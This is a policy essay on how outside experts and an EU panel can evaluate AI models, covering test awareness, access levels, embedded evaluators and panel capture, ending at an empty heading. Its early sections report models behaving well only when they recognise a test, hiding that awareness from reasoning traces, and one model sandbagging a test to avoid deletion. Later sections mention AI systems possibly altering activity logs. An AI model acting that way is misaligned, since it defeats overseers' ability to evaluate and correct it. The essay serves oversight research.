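Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, partly because a model may recognise the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In December 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure does not show how often this changed the model's behaviour.

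Whether it did is harder to measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit records for the same model, but argues that the company gave little idea of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment on the related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The added statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result came from a single task and only a couple of days' work, and peralice called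 it tentative.

Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in OpenAI's tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The rate of bad behaviour in a test can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

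Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial check. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A reviewer who looked only for explicit remarks about testing would have missed most of that awareness.

Passing a test is less reassuring if some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. Suppose a flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.7%. But if half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 8.6%. Both figures are above the 0.1% standard for an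 inquiry.

The number of runs also limits what a test can show. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time under those conditions. Misbehavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in such a test, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a product that handled a million tasks daily.

Tests of ability also suffer from under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything a model can do. A determined attacker who spends months on a model may get much more from it than testers who gave it few attempts or no tools.

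A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, AISI found that models could sometimes do this when prompted but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag without being told to preserve itself, but not how often this happens in official tests.

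According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of general-purpose models to use testing methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to set safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the results. With a safety margin, a developer treats a model that scores just below a dangerous level as if it had reached that level.

A successful demonstration is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failed one. If a model breaks into a well-protected network without help, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the test. If it fails, the testers know only that they did not find the ability with the methods and effort they used. A panel should therefore lower its estimate of the danger when a test finds nothing, but should not dismiss a specific warning on that basis alone.

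### Speculation and alarm fatigue

Critics of a low standard can object that almost any worry would meet it, because someone can always imagine a larger disaster, and a larger disaster lowers the evidence required. If L were a million units instead of 1,000, a probability of one in a million would justify an inquiry costing 1 unit. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new model, so members could justify an inquiry into whichever company they disliked.

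Too many weak flags could also increase misses through alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms start to pay less attention to all of them. In the base-rate example, 86% of flags are false. If officials overlooked half of the correct ones, the system would catch 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, even if the experts were just as accurate as before. A panel known for false alarms would also find it harder to get officials to listen to a serious warning.

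Graded standards, which medicine has used for decades, answer much of this objection. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that researchers proposed in 1980. Below the lower one, a doctor does nothing. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without further tests, and between the two the doctor investigates. A weak flag about an AI model would similarly lead only to a cheap check. With L still at 1,000, a compulsory evaluation that cost 10 units would be justified above a probability of about 1%, and a delay that cost 50 would be justified above about 5%.

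Quick checks also reduce the load on experts. Drug regulators use a simple statistical rule, such as the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), to sort millions of reports before specialists look at them, and Anthropic used automated scans to narrow 481 million records to a few incidents. An AI regulator could have junior staff check whether each flag identifies a model and contains evidence that someone can examine. It could also publish how many flags led to further work, so that members could see when they were raising too many.

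Even with graded standards, a large enough L can justify any response to an imaginary disaster. The regulator should agree on a few levels of severity in advance, with a fixed value of L for each, instead of letting the person raising a flag choose one. It should also require evidence that would be more likely if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. A repeatable result showing that the model helps novices with a step that other models get wrong would meet this requirement. "Nobody has proved this model safe" would not, because it is true of every model. The EU's "reason to suspect" standard is low, but it comes with a similar requirement.

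The reply also assumes that the first step costs the developer little. If customers or investors treated an inquiry as a finding of danger, a false alarm could harm the developer before anyone had examined the model. An inquiry that cost a safe developer 50 units in lost sales should require a probability of about 5%, not 0.1%. Keeping early inquiries confidential would let the regulator use the 0.1% standard.

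## What must the experts be able to see and test?

Experts who suspect a model is dangerous usually need to run it without its safeguards. For some dangers they also need the developer's training records, usage logs and staff. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outsiders see some of this, on terms that limit what the teams can publish. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access, but officials may want evidence of danger first, and outside experts may be unable to get that evidence without access.

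### Levels of access

| Access | What experts can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Abilities that filters hide, and unreleased models |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | Whether it recognised the test |
| Reasoning and internal activity | Whether it noticed the test or planned to deceive | Reasoning that nobody can yet interpret |
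| Weights and fine-tuning | What an attacker could do by retraining it | How the developer uses it |
| Training records and logs | What caused a behaviour and how often it occurs | Events that nobody recorded |
| Interviews with staff | Which tests and records to ask for | Problems that staff haven't noticed |

Experts with only public access to a model can often find reason to suspect that it is dangerous, but they can rarely confirm it. If a chatbot refuses to help with a toxin, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The developer can also change the model without notice or close the tester's account.

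With the safeguards off, testers can measure the ability itself. Some developers also share checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testers can compare versions to see roughly when a worrying behaviour appeared.

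Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this "chain of thought" from customers. It can show that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The chain of thought doesn't always include such recognition, so researchers also study the numerical activity inside a model as it runs, which requires the weights or the developer's help.

Testers who can fine-tune a model can check it for hidden abilities. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of laboratory skills, but 70% after training on a few dozen examples. That little training could hardly have taught it the subject, so the model probably had much of the knowledge already. Testers can do this on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the weights.

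Logs are most useful for rare behaviour. If a model breaks its restrictions in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A log of a million tasks would contain about ten cases, and a scan that caught only half of such cases would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

Interviews take fewer resources. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Experts might sensibly start with a few interviews and then ask for the records that staff mention.

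The access experts need depends on the danger. To measure a model's hacking skill, they mainly need good tools and the ability to query the model with its safeguards off. To find out whether it ignores restrictions in everyday use, they need logs of that use, because a test may not reproduce the conditions that cause the behavior.

### From testing models to examining companies

In 2024 Stephen Casper and other researchers argued that auditors who could only send queries to a model could not examine it rigorously. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect and fine-tune models, and to see documents and data from the developer.

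Evaluators have since argued that outside experts need to examine the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

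Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face breach supports the argument. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the breach. An outsider who could read the messages of the OpenAI team that saw the early signs might have raised the alarm, but one who saw only selected documents would probably not have known what to ask.

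Experts on short visits have already found problems that customers could not have seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research, also exposed new vulnerabilities.

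Finding the cause of an incident requires more access. After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that independent investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. An authority that receives a flag could start with a short inquiry to decide whether a longer one is worthwhile.

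### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

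Redactions can matter almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't judge how METR interpreted the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings.

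The British committee of MPs that wants statutory access to models asked Anthropic about the redactions. In the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December. White declined to supply the unredacted report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

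Embedded evaluators need permission to show their full evidence to at least one public authority that can keep it confidential. A committee of MPs may be the wrong body to hold such secrets, but a regulator that was also refused the evidence could not check the evaluators' warning.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access for independent evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations:

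| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
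| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read their raw chains of thought. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

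The limits on talking to staff could do the most damage. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers have missed a danger might well keep quiet under those conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

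Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company delay an awkward finding by withholding confirmation. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential to the agreement.

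OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. In Apollo's case, it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are among the results outsiders most need, given the cause of the Hugging Face breach.

Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access and redactions can also go to the committee. The committee may act on a serious warning, but the terms Transluce has published don't name any public authority that would receive one. An assessor could find that a model is dangerous and report it to the top of the company without any regulator learning of it.

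The pilots have just begun, and their scope is already disputed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### What the AI Office can demand

Two articles of the EU's AI Act let officials obtain access without the developer's consent. Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the technical documents it must keep under the Act, and any further information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide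 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could cover most of the levels of access, although the law does not list them individually. Officials could request logs as information under Article 91, and argue that "other technical means" include fine-tuning. Neither article explicitly lets officials interview employees. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and procedures, but the provider could choose who attends.

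The European Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model. This would give a panel member direct experience of the model. But under the Commission's rules for the panel, the member must give up any panel task already assigned to them if the Commission concludes that the evaluation could compromise their independence on that task.

The AI Office is also deciding what to expect of evaluators whom companies choose. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such a system is useful because evaluators can do little with access if they don't know what to look for. Discussing METR's access to Anthropic, Irene Solaiman,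 Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

A workshop on embedded evaluation will follow in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts whether evaluators should see internal-only models and deployment logs, how to settle disputes about scope, and how long a provider may delay publication. These questions cover most of the weak points in the OpenAI agreements. So far the AI Office has only asked them, and no provider has to follow the answers.

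### The bootstrapping problem

Experts may be unable to justify a flag without the access that only a flag would give them. An outsider who suspects that a model is hiding a dangerous ability can't prove it without turning off the safeguards or fine-tuning the model. The developer can reasonably ask why it should allow this on suspicion alone.

Article 92 has a similar problem. It lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a qualified alert, but only for models "with systemic risk". A model below the compute threshold may not have that status, and the Commission may need an evaluation to decide whether it should. The best solution is probably to use the article's other ground, which lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance when documents are not enough. Providers must report models with high-impact capabilities, so officials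 could test a model to check whether its provider should have reported it.

One general solution is to require little evidence for the first inquiry. In the earlier example, where 1% of models were dangerous and staff were scarce, an inquiry required about a 2% probability that the model was dangerous, and a withdrawal required about 17%. To get from 1% to 2%, experts need evidence that is about twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. To get from 1% to 17%, they need evidence that is about 20 times as likely. Public tests could plausibly provide enough evidence to start an inquiry, which would give experts the access to look for the rest, evidence about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model.

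The EU has part of this solution, since its panel can ask the Commission for a provider's documents before issuing an alert. But a third of the members must first authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. A member with a modest suspicion may do better to suggest that the AI Office use its own powers under Article 91.

Standing access avoids the problem because evaluators can already examine the models when something goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The access lasted for a fixed period of about a month, so nobody had to suspect a particular model first. Regular exercises like this could uncover dangers that no outsider would have thought to raise.

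However, standing access is concentrated at companies whose models already exceed every compute threshold. It helps with unreleased models and with dangers that compute does not measure. It doesn't cover small developers whose specialised models fall below the threshold, and placing evaluators in every such company would be far too expensive. For those models, a regulator needs the low-standard inquiry and outsiders who are free to test the models they can access.

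### Testing without permission

Outside researchers who test a public model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use. They might have to open several accounts, bypass safeguards or ask for material that the company forbids. The company could close their accounts or sue them, so some will stop before they have enough evidence for a flag.

Companies offer partial protection. OpenAI invites good-faith security research and rewards some reports of vulnerabilities. But the company sets the terms of a bug bounty, and bounties suit flaws better than dangerous abilities. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that developers often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak to the right team, so its authors had to rely on personal contacts. They also found Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks much more open than its programme for chemical, biological,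 radiological and nuclear risks, and attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

A law could protect researchers who use their own accounts, avoid harming real people or systems, collect no more dangerous material than they need, and promptly report what they find. It should protect them from account closures as well as lawsuits. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop a company from closing a critic's account.

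A researcher trying to extract weapons advice looks much like an attacker. If the law accepted a claim of good faith, attackers would make the same claim when caught. Researchers could register sensitive tests with a safety institute beforehand, so that the company could check with the institute. Legal protection would make it safer for researchers to test models through public access, but it would not let them see an unreleased model, a hidden chain of thought or a training log.

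### The costs of access

Leaked weights would be the worst outcome. If ten organisations each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be almost 10%. Evaluators should therefore normally work on the developer's computers, as they do in OpenAI's pilots, and leave the weights there.

Even evaluators who never hold a model's weights need good security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal code names and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output. In 2026, attackers still stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Sixty panel members working from their own universities would be harder to protect. It would be safer for them to read a provider's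 documents on the AI Office's secure system than on their own laptops.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because companies have both good and bad reasons to protect them. Anthropic argues that the details it removed from METR's report could accelerate other developers, which would be a safety concern as well as a commercial one. But a company could use the same argument to hide evidence that its own research was moving dangerously fast. Evaluators could write a full report for the regulator and a redacted one for the public, so that the regulator can check whether each redaction is justified.

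Confidentiality can also prevent a warning. METR's policy tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. This is sensible, since companies would hardly open their systems without it. But it means an evaluator who has seen an alarming result can't mention it informally to a member of the EU's panel. Access agreements need an explicit exception for reports to the authorities, because otherwise the people with the best evidence may be the least able to warn them.

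The tests can also create dangers. A team that fine-tunes a model to reveal its knowledge of pathogens has made a more dangerous model, and the test transcripts may contain usable instructions. The team should delete the model when the work is finished, and show the instructions only to specialists who need them to check the result.

Dependence on the host is harder to remove. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds there and controls any further access. An evaluator in that position has the same reason to avoid a confrontation as a safety institute that tests with the developer's consent. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused, so readers will see some of the pressure. A legal right to continued access would protect evaluators better.

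Evaluators also depend on the host's records, which may be incomplete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record AI activity as critical to security. An expert who relies on logs should ask whether the model could have altered them.

### Models that anyone can download

The bootstrapping problem largely disappears for open-weight models. Researchers can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and study its internal activity without asking the developer. A panel that flags such a model could therefore present stronger technical evidence than it could usually get for a closed one.

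Researchers still lack access to the training records and the developer's staff, so they may be unable to explain why the model behaves as it does. Because people run copies on their own computers, usage logs may not exist in any one place. The model's effects in real use can therefore be harder to measure than those of a closed model, even though its abilities are easier to test.

Publishing a dangerous finding is also riskier when the model is open-weight. If a researcher shows how to remove the safeguards from a closed model, the developer can try to block the method. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep using it. Researchers therefore have even more reason to leave the method out of what they publish.

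The best time to involve outside experts is before the developer publishes the weights, because otherwise they can start testing only when everyone else does. The experts need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, since its built-in refusals offer little protection once anyone can retrain it. Developers can seek such scrutiny themselves. In 2025, for example, METR recommended changes to the risk experiments that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI responded to the recommendations.

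## How can a panel be protected from capture and reprisal?

A panel is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of the companies it reviews, the government that appoints it or a faction within it. Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with the companies. They don't stop a government from replacing advisers it dislikes or correct an assumption that most of the experts share. The EU's scientific panel has fairly clear rules about ties to AI companies but weaker protection from the Commission, which could replace all 60 members in 2028 without dismissing anyone. People inside AI companies face more personal risk than panel members when they raise a concern, because they can lose their jobs and whistleblower laws protect only some of them.

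### Ties to the companies under review

The best evidence on financial ties comes from the FDA, whose committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, published an analysis of 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial interests in the affected companies with members who had none:

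| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the maker's favour | Chance of such a vote, if it is 50% for a member without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Advisory board of the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drugs, and those experts might have voted the same way without the fee. The study also covers only ties that members disclosed. The FDA had already kept some people with serious conflicts off the committees, so the link might be stronger where nobody screens the members.

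An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues covered 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. They found only a weak link between ties and votes, and excluding members with conflicts would not have changed any vote's outcome. This is reassuring about lopsided votes, but a small bias can decide a close one. Suppose each of the EU panel's 60 members independently has a 50% chance of supporting an alert. The alert then has about a 45% chance of getting the 31 votes it needs. If ten members have ties that lower their chance of supporting it to 40%, which matches Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49, the alert's chance falls to about 35%.

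Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to several companies may not apply to AI. A drug's maker and its competitors usually want opposite results, so a member's ties to both may cancel out. AI developers also compete, but they might all prefer the AI Office to set a high standard of evidence for alerts, so ties to four developers could bias a member more on that question than ties to one.

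Some payments come after the vote. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. The companies may have just wanted to hire leading specialists, but a declaration of past interests can't reveal a job a member hopes to get.

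A panel member can also be tied to a company through a nonprofit that the company funds. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers and belong to groups that drug companies fund. (Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter.) Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the United Nations' AI panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's investor is more remote than a salary from the company, and it doesn't make the panel's findings wrong, but a disclosure form that covered only payments from AI developers would miss it.

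### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. The committee's recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. Kennedy argued that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence.

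Kanter and two colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict had in fact fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. A conflict could justify removing the member who had it, but Kennedy removed everyone. His department also gave a more political reason. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of whom had joined in 2024, so without dismissals the Trump administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms normally slow this kind of change, but they didn't protect this panel because the secretary could end them early.

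Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. In late June the new committee voted to recommend against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In December it voted 8 to 3 to end its recommendation that every baby whose mother had tested negative get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, had lost her job in August. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the vaccine committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied this.

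Many doctors and states then looked elsewhere for advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a vaccine schedule that departed from the CDC's, and groups of states began issuing joint recommendations. They could do this because most of the evidence on vaccines is public. If a government replaced an AI panel, outside scientists would find it harder to provide a substitute, because much of the evidence about unreleased models belongs to the developers.

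A government can also weaken its advisers by consulting them less often. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that the FDA usually followed its committees' advice between 2010 and 2021, but consulted fewer committees over time. When the agency disagreed with its advisers, it tended to favour approval more than they did. The fall in consultations doesn't prove that officials were avoiding unwelcome advice. Members of the EU panel have some protection against this because they can start an alert without being asked.

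### A small field with shared assumptions

Experts who trained in the same places and rely on the same methods can make the same mistake, even if they are free of financial ties and political pressure. According to the University of Cambridge, three members of the EU panel, including its chair, belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more are former members. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the appointment of another three. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, also sits on the EU's, so the two panels' conclusions are not fully independent.

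The Commission's selection rules allow no more than three panel members from any one country, but a mix of nationalities doesn't ensure a variety of views. For example, the eight members linked to the Cambridge centre and the Max Planck institute have eight different nationalities.

A shared outlook can cause misses as well as false alarms. Specialists in loss of control might give too much weight to a strange test result and too little to fraud that a weaker model makes cheap to commit. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson describe this kind of blind spot when they complain that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Such blind spots can arise without bad faith, and a declaration of interests wouldn't reveal them.

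The usual defence of some overlap is that too few people have the necessary skills to avoid it. The FDA has used a similar argument for advisers with financial conflicts. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it granted them waivers when an interest was so small that it was unlikely to affect their integrity and the need for their services outweighed the possible conflict.

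The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, rejected this defence before the EU chose its panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them, and that it would not struggle to find excellent and impartial academics. But the same letter quotes a US antitrust official who thought that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields. If he was right, a panel of 60 with no conflicts might include no one who had worked with an unreleased model.

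A shortage of experts is a better excuse for appointing like-minded ones than for hiding their disagreements. A useful rule in another of the European Commission's expert groups, which works on how to monitor the EU's research "missions", gives members who vote against an opinion or abstain the right to attach their reasons to it. The regulation that governs the AI panel gives its members no such right, although the panel could add one to its rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

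### The EU panel's rules

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires panel members to serve in a personal capacity, so an employer can't send someone else in their place. During their two-year term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Limiting the ban to such contracts is sensible, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its provider, but someone has to decide which contracts count. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest. The final version requires only independence from providers.

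Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers the previous five years of employment, consultancy, advisory roles and research support, including support for the member's institution. It also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work, and the interests of parents, partners and children.

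The Commission can appoint someone with a declared interest but exclude them from certain discussions or votes. It publishes all members' declarations but asks search engines not to list them. This protects members' relatives from casual searches, but it also makes the declarations harder for journalists to find.

The regulation lets the Commission end the membership of anyone who resigns, loses their independence or breaks confidentiality. The AI Office can also dismiss a member who breaches the independence rules. Neither may remove someone just for giving unwelcome advice, so members are better protected from dismissal than those of the American vaccine committee. However, the call for applications adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's work. A member dismissed on that ground alone could argue that the call can't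 override the regulation.

Reappointment is a bigger weakness. All 60 members' terms end together in 2028. The Commission can then renew the members it likes and drop the others without having to find fault with them. A member who wants a second term therefore has some reason not to annoy the officials who will decide on it.

Those officials also deal with the panel every day, because the AI Office helps to run its secretariat. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so it can affect who votes on an alert that the AI Office may not want. If six members had to step aside, an alert would still need 31 votes, or 57% of the remaining 54. The arrangement is practical, since the panel needs administrative help and officials who understand its work, but it resembles the problem in US pathogen research, where funders decided which of their own projects needed outside review.

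Weak conflict rules could also help a company overturn a decision. In March 2024 the EU's highest court quashed the Commission's refusal to authorise a French company's drug for alcohol dependence, according to LexisNexis' *Court of Justice finds that scientific experts’ conflicts of interest meant refusal*. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains that the European Medicines Agency must itself ensure that its experts have no conflict of interest, and can't require the applicant to prove that one of them was biased. ICCL cites the case as a warning for the AI panel. If the Commission designated a model after an alert, its developer might challenge the decision over one panel member's ties.

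Stricter rules can also cause delays. After the ruling, the medicines agency annulled advice that an expert group had given on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi only days earlier. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that this delayed the drug's approval process for reasons unrelated to the drug. An urgent alert about an AI model could be delayed in the same way if someone discovered a conflict of interest after the vote. It would be much better to check members' ties to the developer before they start work on the alert.

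### Members who work for model evaluators

Several members have professional links to organisations that test models for AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which are two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which studies AI safety and tests models for weaknesses.

Such links don't break the panel's rules by themselves. The regulation restricts contracts between a member and a provider, but does not mention those between a member's employer and a provider. The declaration form partly covers this gap, because it includes a question about outside support for a member's institution. Financial arrangements also differ between organisations. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

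FAR.AI also has a link to the Commission. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that the Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including assessments of leading models. The panel's independence rules cover ties to AI providers, so they don't restrict paid work for the office that the panel advises.

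These arrangements are common in a field where few people have tested unreleased models, and they could sway a member in either direction. A member might worry that their employer would lose access to a company's models after a critical vote, or might expect stricter rules to increase demand for testing. Excluding evaluators from the panel would remove both concerns, but the panel would lose some of its most relevant experience. A better compromise would let them present evidence and answer questions about a company their employer works with, but not vote on an alert about it. The number of votes required should then fall in proportion, so that a recusal doesn't count as a vote against the alert.

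### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

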